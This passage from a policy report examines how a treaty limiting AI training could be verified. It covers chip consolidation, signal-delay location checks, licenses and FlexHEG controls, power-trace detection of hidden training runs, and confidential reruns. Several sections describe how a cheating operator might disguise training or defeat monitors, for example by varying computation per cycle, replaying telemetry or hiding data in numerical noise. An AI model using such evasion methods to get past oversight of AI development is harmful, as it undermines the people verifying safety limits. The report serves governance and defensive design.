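Even the low end of that range would matter to a verifier, because 10,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run in little more than a day. Many of the smuggled chips may well be in ordinary commercial data centers, whose owners would have to declare them under an agreement. But an owner who bought chips illegally has a reason not to declare them, and a government that benefited from the smuggling has a reason to let the owner hide them.

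Estimates of the world stock are also far too imprecise to reveal a false declaration. A 1 percent error in a total of 15 million H100-equivalents is 150,000, enough for more than 9,000 clusters of 16. If governments declared 14.85 million, nobody could tell from sales figures alone whether the other 150,000 were hidden, broken or never made.

### The first declaration

Chips that a government leaves out of its first declaration are especially hard to find later because they do not affect the balance. If a government hides 5,000 chips before the first count and keeps them hidden, they are missing from both *PB* and *PE*, so MUF is zero and may stay zero for years. Sampling does not help, because inspectors draw their sample from a list that omits the hidden chips.

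Inspectors can accurately verify a declaration that is incomplete, as they did in Iraq. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly building a program to enrich uranium for weapons. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council demanded a full account. Iraq first replied in April 1991, denying that it had any material for nuclear weapons. That summer, inspectors found equipment for enriching uranium, and in July Iraq admitted to several enrichment programs.

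South Africa had a much better outcome, but verification took about two years, even though the country had given up its weapons and was opening its records. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It then gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material. To check whether the inventory was complete, inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much enriched uranium it could have produced, then compared the estimate with the declaration. In 1993, the year President de Klerk revealed the weapons program, the IAEA concluded that the figures were consistent.

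After these cases, the IAEA began a program in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access than an ordinary safeguards agreement. If a country has accepted both agreements and the IAEA finds no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in it, the agency can draw a "broader conclusion" that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It may then inspect some declared sites less intensively. According to the EU, by June 2026 the IAEA had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with both agreements in force.

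Chip inspectors would have fewer clues than the IAEA has. Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that a laboratory may detect on a cloth wiped across a wall, even years later. Removing a server from a room leaves no such trace. A running server draws power and gives off heat, but a cluster of 40 chips would hardly stand out from a small factory. Scher and colleagues would therefore combine power consumption data with other evidence, such as whistleblower reports.

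Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider two ways to establish a starting point for the count. Owners could report their chips and let inspectors check, or monitors could track new chips from the factory onward. Either way, cameras or secure functions in the chips would then be needed to confirm that the chips stayed in place. Owners' reports cover existing chips but are vulnerable to omissions like Iraq's. Factory monitoring gives a far more reliable record, but only of chips made after monitoring begins.

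Production records could narrow the gap, much as the enrichment plant's records did in South Africa. Nvidia and TSMC should have a good idea of how many chips they have made and who first bought them. Inspectors could compare those totals with what governments declared and ask about the difference. They would learn how many chips were missing from the declarations, but not necessarily where those chips had gone after the second or third sale.

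Undeclared chips would also become less of a problem over time, unlike plutonium, which stays usable for thousands of years. If the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip came from a monitored factory, chips with a complete record would make up about 70 percent of the world's capacity after one year and 91 percent after two. The undeclared chips would also wear out. But an agreement to restrain AI might well slow the production of new chips, which would leave the old ones with a larger share of the total. Hidden chips also wouldn't become harmless as their share shrank, since better algorithms could let the same 5,000 chips train a more capable model each year until they broke down.

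## Why not leave chips where they are and put the controls on the chip?

Inspectors would have to count chips in person because most chips cannot yet send reports that a suspicious government could trust. Engineers are trying to change that with on-chip governance mechanisms, which are functions in a chip or its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls it) that report or limit where or how people use the chip. If a determined cheat could not defeat these mechanisms, a verifier could monitor chips in any building and nobody would have to move them.

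On-chip controls would help most with small clusters, where consolidation is weakest. If every new chip stopped working without a valid license, the authorities would not need to find a hidden cluster of 40, because its chips would soon be useless. The control would also stay with a chip through several resales, whereas inspectors at a declared site learn only that the chip has left. A university could keep its 40 H100s on campus. Scher and Thiergart note that a location check could work without physical access and might disclose only the general area where a chip is. A government may well prefer that to foreign inspectors in its data centers. Nobody could take control of a country's AI by occupying a few buildings, unless the controls offered another way to do it.

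### Locating a chip by signal delay

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate AI chips, because its signals are easy to fake and often do not penetrate the walls of a data center. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes an alternative that uses "landmark" servers around the world. A landmark sends a message to a chip, the chip replies, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km a second, so if *v* is that speed and *t* is the time for the round trip, the distance to the chip is at most

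*d* = *v* × *t* / 2.

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. If a landmark in Singapore received such a reply, the chip could not be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because that round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals travel at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a cautious verifier would allow for 1,500 km. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but an owner cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Near a border, the landmark has to be close to the chip. A landmark in Hanoi, less than 200 km from China, would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule China out.

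The landmark must also verify which chip replied, so the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. If a chip never replies, it may be smuggled, broken or switched off, and someone has to go and check.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that a software version of location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That is very cheap, but the method suits export controls better than a treaty. For export controls, the United States mainly wants to know whether a chip has reached China. Under an agreement between the two countries, China would have many chips legally, and knowing that one was within 100 km of Beijing would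 not show whether it was in a declared data center or a secret one.

### From reports to limits

Attestation is a signed report of what software a chip is running. Nvidia (2026) offers a version in Fleet Intelligence, its free service for monitoring data-center chips. A program on the server collects measurements of the chip's firmware, which the chip signs with a certificate stored on it. An Nvidia server compares the measurements with those of the genuine firmware and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. A pass shows that nobody has altered the firmware, but not whether the owner is training a model or using one to answer customers' questions. To show that, the chip would also have to sign a fingerprint of the program and the model, inside a protected area that the owner could not tamper with. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips can adequately protect this area from a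 well-resourced state.

Licenses go further, because they can stop a chip. An authority would sign a short message containing the chip's identifier and an expiry date, and the chip would check the signature and run until that date. The license could instead cover an amount of computation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the H100 already has counters that track its operations, and RAND, an American research institute, has suggested adding logic to cap operations at a licensed maximum. At the speed assumed earlier in this report, a license for 10^22 FLOP would last an H100 about 117 days. But 100 chips with such licenses could together perform 10^24 FLOP, the size at which the MIRI draft bans a training run, so the authority would also have to control which chips worked together.

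The authority could deactivate a chip remotely in two ways. It could send a command to stop, but the owner could block the command by unplugging the network cable. Or it could decline to renew the chip's license, and the chip would stop when the license expired, even if it was disconnected. Until then, however, the chip would keep working. If licenses lasted 30 days, a government that broke the rules just after a renewal could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP with about 390 H100s. With daily licenses, it would need about 11,700, but an outage at the licensing authority could then shut down hospitals and banks that relied on the chips. No practical license period would stop a data center with 100,000 H100s, which could finish the run in under three hours.

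Another approach limits communication between chips. During training, chips exchange gradients, the proposed adjustments to a model's parameters. Inference on text mostly sends words in and out, which takes far less data. A model with 100 billion parameters has 200 gigabytes of gradients if each takes 16 bits. A link carrying one megabyte a second could pass about 250,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) every second, but would need more than two days to pass a single set of gradients. A training run may need thousands of such exchanges, though better methods of distributed training could reduce the traffic.

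Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links out of it. They think engineers could do this with small changes to existing technology if inspectors had physical access. Such groups would help against very large runs, but they are too big to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, since 128 H100s could finish a run of that size on their own in about 91 days. For the run to take two years, the groups could have no more than 16 chips.

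The most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or FlexHEG, could combine most of these functions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor monitors the instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip, and its firmware can enforce rules, such as a limit on total training computation. It could also save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with what the owner declared. In one version, the enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Governments could change the rules by updating the firmware, without making new chips. This is useful because nobody knows what a treaty will need to restrict in five years, but it also makes control of the updates very valuable.

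### What engineers have built since 2024

In 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated how long such mechanisms would take to develop, depending on the adversary. For use against a capable state that would try to cheat secretly but would suffer badly if caught, they expected ideal solutions to take two to five years, with less secure versions possible within months. The treaty notes on the If Anyone Builds It website cite these figures, report no significant progress more than a year later, and effectively count the two to five years from 2025 instead, which would put robust mechanisms between 2027 and 2030.

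Location software has advanced quickly since then. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* reports that a small team of generalist programmers built a working signal-delay check for the H100 in a few weeks, using software anyone could obtain. Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service in December 2025 and made it generally available the following May. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, which then covered more than 100,000 chips. That is probably no more than a few percent of the world's AI chips. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person, so it evidently does not expect the software to be enough.

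Fleet Intelligence is much weaker than the controls a treaty would need. The program only reads data and cannot switch a chip off. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs attributes this choice to fears of a manufacturer's kill switch. Attestation works on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Chips that meter their own computation are further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, cites a rating of "low technological readiness" for on-chip mechanisms and a lack of working prototypes. People have also compromised secured chips before. The record since 2024 therefore supports the easier half of the estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers, but the harder half remains untested.

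### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that in early December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final version of the annual defense authorization bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) gave the department a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the final text keeps that deadline, the rule could come near the end of 2027.

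The chip industry first called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not confirm his account. Still, Nvidia has decided to require Fleet Intelligence abroad, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend, at least for approximate location.

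The Act would not necessarily lead to better chips, because companies could comply through inspections or sworn statements instead of signal-delay checks. It also would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as *requiring* one. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans to introduce a stricter proposal next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before going online.

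Even that would fall well short of what a treaty needs. The Act covers chips that leave the United States, so China would learn nothing from it about the chips in Virginia or Texas, and the US government would learn nothing about chips that Chinese companies design and make at home.

### Why MIRI would gather the chips first

MIRI's case for consolidation is mainly about existing chips, which have weak security features. Their owners could decline to install monitoring software, and the chips would keep working without it because they were not designed to stop. Inspectors and cameras avoid this problem because they do not depend on the chip.

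Technicians could retrofit old chips with these controls, and consolidation would then not need to last. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The treaty notes also say that secure chips could eventually make consolidation unnecessary. They express optimism that retrofitting would take one to two years once a good mechanism existed, if somebody were already tracking the chips.

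Consolidation would help with retrofitting as well as inspection. A retrofit that adds an enclosure requires technicians to find and handle every chip. Retrofitting ten million chips in two years would mean handling nearly 14,000 a day. Technicians could perhaps manage that in a few hundred large halls, but hardly if they had to visit every laboratory and office with a server.

Replacement would help too. If every new chip had good controls and the world's computing capacity kept growing at its recent rate, the old chips would make up about 9 percent of that capacity within two years. That would still be enough for a great many forbidden runs.

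### Comparing the two

| | Chips in declared facilities | Scattered chips with on-chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Inspectors could start with existing tools | Location software exists; controls that resist states may take years |
| Old chips | Covered once somebody finds them | Need a retrofit or a cooperative owner |
| Main costs | Transport, floor space, permanent inspectors | Chip design, retrofits, a licensing system |
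| Privacy | Outsiders enter the building | Outsiders stay out, but the controls may have access to everything the chip does |
| Power to stop the chips | Whoever controls the site or its electricity | Whoever holds the signing keys |

The costs are hard to compare because the cheap on-chip mechanisms could not replace consolidation. A $1 million system could help catch smugglers, but fitting millions of chips with tamper-proof enclosures and second processors would cost far more, and nobody will have a reliable figure until someone does it at scale. The costs of consolidation are more predictable, though they fall heavily on small owners and continue for as long as inspectors stay.

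On privacy, a signal-delay check is clearly the milder measure. It discloses a rough location and nothing about the owner's work. Critics of tracking nonetheless compare it with the Clipper Chip, an American proposal of the 1990s to put a government backdoor in encryption hardware, and Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location features would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The comparison is weak for a program that only answers a timed message. It is much stronger for FlexHEG, whose second processor has access to the AI chip's data by design. The design is supposed to release only the agreed facts, such as whether a run stayed below a limit, but owners would have to trust that the firmware did nothing else. An inspector with a clipboard might learn less.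 (Monitoring equipment outside the chip raises privacy problems of its own.)

Foreign customers would have a further reason for distrust, because attestation on Nvidia's chips depends on certificates that derive from Nvidia, which is subject to American law. China could reasonably suspect that the US government might compel Nvidia to approve false reports, and the United States would have the same suspicion of Huawei. In a declared facility, inspectors from both countries can at least look at the same servers.

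### Who holds the keys

If scattered chips all depend on the same licensing key, the power to stop them stays with whoever controls that key. In a consolidated system without on-chip controls, anyone who wanted to stop the world's AI chips would have to reach every site, or its power supply, in every country. A central licensing authority could stop chips in ten thousand buildings by declining to sign a message. It could also stop one company's chips while leaving a competitor's running next door, which is difficult to do by cutting off the electricity. A thief who copied the key could license forbidden chips anywhere.

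The power to stop the chips is therefore more concentrated in the dispersed system. Its supporters can answer that cryptography allows several parties to share a key. If *n* governments each hold a part and any *k* of them can renew a license together, the chips stop only if at least *n* − *k* + 1 of them refuse. With five governments, any one could halt every chip if all five had to sign. If three signatures were enough, three governments would have to refuse.

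Belfield lists multiparty control among the features that advanced chips might have and compares it to "distributing a veto". Plan A does this by letting either the United States or China halt the chips. It is hard to choose *k*, the number of governments that must consent for the chips to keep running. If *k* is high, one hostile or careless government can shut down everyone's AI, and if it is low, a few governments can keep their chips running over the objections of the rest. Which of these is worse cannot be settled mathematically, and the parties would still have to agree on who may order a shutdown and for what reasons.

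Sharing the licensing key is also not enough if one party alone can sign firmware updates, because that party might be able to use an update to remove the license check or give itself sole power to stop chips. The parties would have to share the firmware-signing key too and examine each update before signing it, which would slow urgent security repairs.

### Combining the two

Most of these mechanisms would work better in a declared facility. A camera that records anyone opening a server makes up for a weak enclosure, because a cheater has to avoid being seen as well as defeat the hardware. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready.

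The controls would help the inspectors in return, because without them the inspectors would have to count the chips very often to catch a large theft in time. If each chip sent a signed reply every day, the operator would have to explain any missing replies the next morning, and the inspectors could go straight to those chips. They would still need to check a sample by hand in case somebody had copied the signing keys.

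A treaty could also set different rules for large and small clusters. Large data centers would keep permanent inspectors, since even daily licenses would expire too late to stop a violation there. Small clusters could stay with their owners if their chips had licenses and strict limits on outside communication. The university would then have to choose between sending its old H100s to a declared facility and buying new chips to keep on campus.

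Retrofitted chips could leave the declared facilities as well, once the parties accepted that the controls were secure. A government would have good reason to refuse if it suspected the other had found a flaw, but it might also refuse simply because it wanted to keep monitoring its rival's chips. A treaty that promised temporary consolidation would therefore need to specify in advance what test the new controls had to pass and who would carry it out.

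## What would inspectors see of customers' computation?

Inspectors need to find out what the chips are computing as well as count them. Article VII of the MIRI draft would require governments to accept continuous on-site checks of all chip use at declared clusters. It lists possible methods, from metering power to rerunning customers' jobs, and leaves the choice to the Coalition Technical Body. The checks are meant to catch forbidden training, but the same clusters may hold patient records, a bank's software and the code of an unreleased product. Scher and colleagues say the methods should be secure and, where possible, narrow, so that inspectors learn only what they need.

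| Method | What it can show | What it may expose | Does it separate training from inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter on the building | How busy the site is | Business volume | Often, if training uses most of the power |
| Traffic volumes | How much data moves, and where | Business volume, customers' habits | Partly |
| Cameras and resident inspectors | Whether anyone moves chips or cables | Layout, suppliers, staff | No |
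| Current probe on each chip | The kind of work on that chip | Experiment schedules, possibly model designs and user text | Usually, in laboratory tests |
| Declared workloads | What the operator claims each chip did | Customers, experiment schedules, model sizes | Only if the operator is honest |
| Reruns of declared work | Whether a declared job gives the recorded result | Code, models, prompts and personal data, unless something shields them | Yes, for the jobs that inspectors rerun |

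### Detecting training from power use

During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, and they draw less power during the exchange. In a large run this cycle repeats about once a second, so it shows up in the whole building's electricity supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a program that tracks the cycle as it speeds up and slows down. In five-minute recordings, the program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the recordings of inference. It needed only two meter readings a second.

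At that rate, a site would produce about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues did better by judging a whole day of recordings together. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, they caught at least 87 percent of the runs that used the best disguise they found, which was to vary the amount of work in each cycle. In small-scale tests, this disguise required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computation for the same result.

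However, the power data came from a simulation in which the hidden run used 90 percent of the computing load. A cheater could use a much smaller share. One percent of a site with 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, which could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days while the other 99,000 answered customers' questions. A meter on the building would probably miss it. Other equipment with a similar cycle could also cause false alarms.

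To find such a small run, inspectors would have to measure racks or individual chips. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. From five-second recordings, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the model's parameters. Disguised training was hardest to detect when it mixed inference with small updates to a few added parameters. Their detector caught between 48 and 88 percent of these cases, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent after they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update. The disguises they tested reduced the operator's training speed by between 28 and 69 percent.

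Chips also report their own power, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these readings, taken once a second, to identify training with 98.2 percent accuracy on nine models of Nvidia processor. Their method wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work, and its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised cases. The readings contain no code or customer data, which is an advantage for privacy. But the operator's software delivers them, so a dishonest operator could replay old readings unless the hardware prevented it.

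Another approach is to record what permitted work looks like on a particular chip and flag anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 with a very small language model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if this rate held across 100,000 chips, inspectors would face about 11,000 false alarms an hour and would have to look for many chips raising an alarm together.

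The weak point is the recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the half hour of recordings used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of disguised run. The monitor also raised no alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. They would need to control exactly what a chip was doing while they made their recordings.

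### Reinforcement learning

Neither test with current probes included reinforcement learning, which developers now use for much of the improvement in their models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, and adjusting the model is training. A developer can run these steps on different chips, and a probe on a chip that only wrote answers would correctly report inference even though the chip was part of a training run.

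This matters because the MIRI draft would also prohibit using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train existing models. At the speeds assumed for the draft's other limits, 100,000 H100s would exceed that in 17 minutes and 1,000 in 28 hours. The limit would restrict little unless the computation used to generate answers counted toward it.

Slow links between groups of chips would help less than they do against ordinary training. The chips that write answers need a new copy of the model from time to time, which could take days to send over such a link. But a developer could train a small add-on instead of the whole model. If the add-on were a thousandth of the model's size, each update would take only minutes to send.

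### Traffic, cameras and resident inspectors

Network traffic is a better clue, because an answer for a customer leaves the building, while an answer for reinforcement learning goes to a scoring program and then to the chips that adjust the model. If a group of chips generated far more text than customers received, inspectors would have reason to ask why. The explanation could be innocent, such as a company using a model to summarize its own archive.

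Encryption hides the content of traffic but not its volume or timing, which a competitor could use to estimate how fast a business was growing. Even with the full content, inspectors might not be able to tell what the chips were doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warns that an operator could smuggle data out in digits that look like random noise.

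Cameras and inspectors in the hall would see little of the computation. They would mainly stop staff from moving chips or adding fast cables to get around the limits on links. The United States already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant and bars meat producers from slaughtering animals unless government inspectors are present. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving certain former missile plants, but could not enter the plants. Scher and colleagues think that watching a data center from outside in this way would provide some clues but not enough assurance.

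### Declaring work and running it again

An operator could also keep a register of every job, with the chips it used and the time it took. Inspectors would then check that the unexplained chip time was too little for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1 percent of the chip time equals 1,000 chips running around the clock, so an operator who could not account for it might be hiding a forbidden run. The register would also show who the customers were and when a laboratory had begun a large experiment.

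To check the register's accuracy, inspectors could rerun randomly chosen jobs, much as they would sample chips during a count. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues set two conditions for a convincing rerun. The declared job must produce the claimed result, and there must be no practical way to produce such a declaration without doing the job. They also want to stop a cheater from stitching together pieces of different training runs and presenting them as one. To prevent this, inspectors could, for instance, require the operator to feed in the training data in a verifiably random order.

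Rounding complicates the comparison. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and the result can depend on the order of the steps, so two runs of the same computation may differ slightly even without cheating. If inspectors tolerate small differences, a cheater can hide messages or extra work in them. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that an auditor with enough information about the original setup could reproduce inference exactly, even on a different model of Nvidia chip, if the software avoided certain operations. For training, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports small numerical errors that grow as the auditor recomputes longer stretches, which is a reason to check short segments.

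Reruns provide the strongest evidence about declared work, but they require the most sensitive material: the code, the model and the data. For a chatbot, the data includes what people typed into it.

### Checking secrets without seeing them

Harack and colleagues propose a way to rerun work without showing it to the inspectors. It needs simple verification devices in the operator's data center, plus a separate, neutral data center that both governments help build, inspect and guard.

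The devices would sit on the network links between groups of chips. They would save a full copy of the traffic for the operator and send the inspectors only a cryptographic commitment, a short string that does not reveal the data but would no longer match them if the operator changed them. When inspectors wanted to check a job, the operator would send the saved data, encrypted, to the neutral center. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the commitment, test whether the job complied with the rules, and release the verdict. Each government could examine the other's testing code before it ran. Another version relies on security features already built into some AI chips, so it has the problems of on-chip attestation.

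Simple devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so two rival governments could make them together or take samples apart to check them. Neither could fully check the inside of a modern AI chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install such devices within several months of focused work. But they leave open how expensive and difficult it would be to use them at scale, and in mid-2025 they knew of no system that achieved what they had in mind. They judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data-center computation, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. The MIRI draft's deadlines are much shorter, so inspectors would have to rely on more intrusive methods at first, or keep many chips switched off.

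A verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant" is a single bit of information, but many verdicts together can reveal much more. An inspector who could freely choose 20 yes-or-no questions could distinguish about a million possibilities, such as different designs of a secret model. Operators would therefore want to approve the questions as well as the code, and to limit how often inspectors could ask them.

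Some cases will need human judgment. Harack and colleagues suggest that trusted assessors could look at selected material inside the neutral center and report only a verdict. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, they might have to accept a ban on working for governments or AI companies for several years. In an extreme case, they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations. The neutral center would also be a very attractive target for spies, and according to Harack and colleagues, no civilian AI data center is believed to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities.

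### What cloud companies already see

A company that rents out chips already knows who its customers are, how many chips each one uses and for how long, because it has to bill them. It can also measure their power use and network traffic. Scher and colleagues suggest building on this routine monitoring. Meters and registers would therefore record little about an ordinary customer that the company doesn't already know, but a foreign government might learn that information too.

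A cloud company can rent out a machine without reading the customer's code, and some chips have security features meant to prevent it from reading that code. But a company that runs a chatbot handles its users' prompts, and many AI companies already scan them for signs that someone is trying to make a biological weapon. Laboratories that own their data centers would notice the biggest change, because no outside company now sees even how much electricity each of their chips uses.

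The content of customers' computation could matter much more if inspectors also had to check how people used existing models. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to establish that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an old one for dangerous research. Inspectors could not tell a chemistry lesson from a plan for a better training algorithm with a power meter, so a person or program would have to read the conversation.

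### Transparency against security

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the inspectors might also have been spies. Daley recounts the episode in an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, an American publication on defense and foreign policy, and argues that the numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could accept.

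The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this problem as a general reason why arms control is rare. A government needs enough access to judge whether a rival is complying, but that access may also show the government weaknesses it could exploit in a war. The conflict is worst when inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. Missile silos are relatively easy to inspect because they are large, stay in one place and have few other uses. A fermenter is much harder, since it can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Like silos, AI data centers are large and conspicuous, but the same chips can serve shoppers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon.

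Daley proposes that inspectors should be able to separate evidence of compliance from secret information, and that the inspected party should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability" and admits that nobody has shown it would work for AI chips against a hostile state.

A slow meter on a building would reveal the least, since two readings a second carry little detail about any one job. Probes on individual chips could reveal more. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a chip even when its security features are on. Kimpson took about 200,000 readings a second, and Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million, although their detector worked almost as well at about 39,000. Sealing the detector in a box that deletes its recordings and reports only alarms could solve this, but both governments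 would have to trust the box.

Daley points out that even bare compliance reports, taken as a series, might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. Better AI would make such inferences easier, including from reports that inspectors filed years earlier. Releasing the reports monthly would hide some of the timing, but a large data center could finish a forbidden run long before the next report.

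### Lessons from chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem with rules known as managed access. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. During the inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists. If it keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance another way. Data centers could adopt much of this when inspectors count chips, for example by covering screens and unrelated machines.

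The rule on samples resembles the neutral data center's verdict because inspectors learn whether a forbidden substance is present but not what else the factory makes. However, inspectors can identify a nerve agent by its known structure, while forbidden training uses the same chips and much the same arithmetic as permitted training. The two often differ only in the total amount of computation, which inspectors can't determine from a single sample.

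Managed access is also slow. The host has up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, enough time for about 2,600 H100s to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. Challenge inspections could therefore supplement the continuous monitoring in Article VII but not replace it. They also have little track record, because no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

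American law also limits inspections. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Under the 1998 act that implements the convention, the government must get a warrant if an owner refuses to admit the inspectors. For a routine inspection, it can get an administrative warrant by showing that it chose the site under a reasonable plan. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, with evidence of a probable violation.

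These rules suit visits better than permanent monitoring. Congress could make continuous inspection a condition of running a large AI data center, much as it does for slaughterhouses, but courts might not accept warrantless searches. In 2015, the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four industries as so closely regulated that the usual warrant rules did not apply: liquor, guns, mining and automobile junkyards. The owner's consent also may not cover customers' data. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the government needed a warrant to read emails stored by an internet provider, and a court might well treat prompts the same way.

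The neutral data center could meet even stronger resistance. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it insisted that no sample collected in the United States leave the country for analysis. Sending an American company's model abroad for a rerun would be a similar transfer, even if the model were encrypted, and the model would be far more valuable than a chemical sample.

### Military and intelligence sites

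The 1998 act also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Article VII of the MIRI draft is less permissive. At sensitive sites, it would allow more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security, but governments would still have to show that these sites were not being used to train forbidden models. Scher and colleagues expect that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and worry that other members might think the lighter treatment unfair.

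Applying lighter rules to some sites would be risky as well as unfair, because a government that planned to cheat would probably choose the sites where inspectors saw least. One safeguard would be to limit how many AI chips a site could have under the lighter rules. A forbidden run on a hundred H100s, for example, would take months, which would give intelligence agencies or occasional inspections some chance of detecting it. Large military AI projects would exceed such a limit, so their owners would have to accept closer checks.

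Restrictions on the chips could sometimes replace inspection of the computation. Article VII would allow limits on the chips' speed, memory and numerical precision. For example, a weapons laboratory that uses AI chips for physics simulations might accept a device that allowed only 64-bit arithmetic, which is far slower than the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic used for AI. Inspectors would check the restriction without seeing the simulations.

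### Switching off chips that nobody can verify

If none of these methods gives enough assurance, Article VII requires the owner to power the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. This check exposes no secrets and needs only a crude power meter. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the owner. Without this rule, a government could block every intrusive method on grounds of privacy or national security and keep computing.

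Leaving 100,000 H100s idle would waste about $1.7 million of hardware a day at mid-2025 prices, assuming the chips last five years, and the lost business could be worth more. These losses would give owners a strong reason to accept monitoring they would otherwise refuse.

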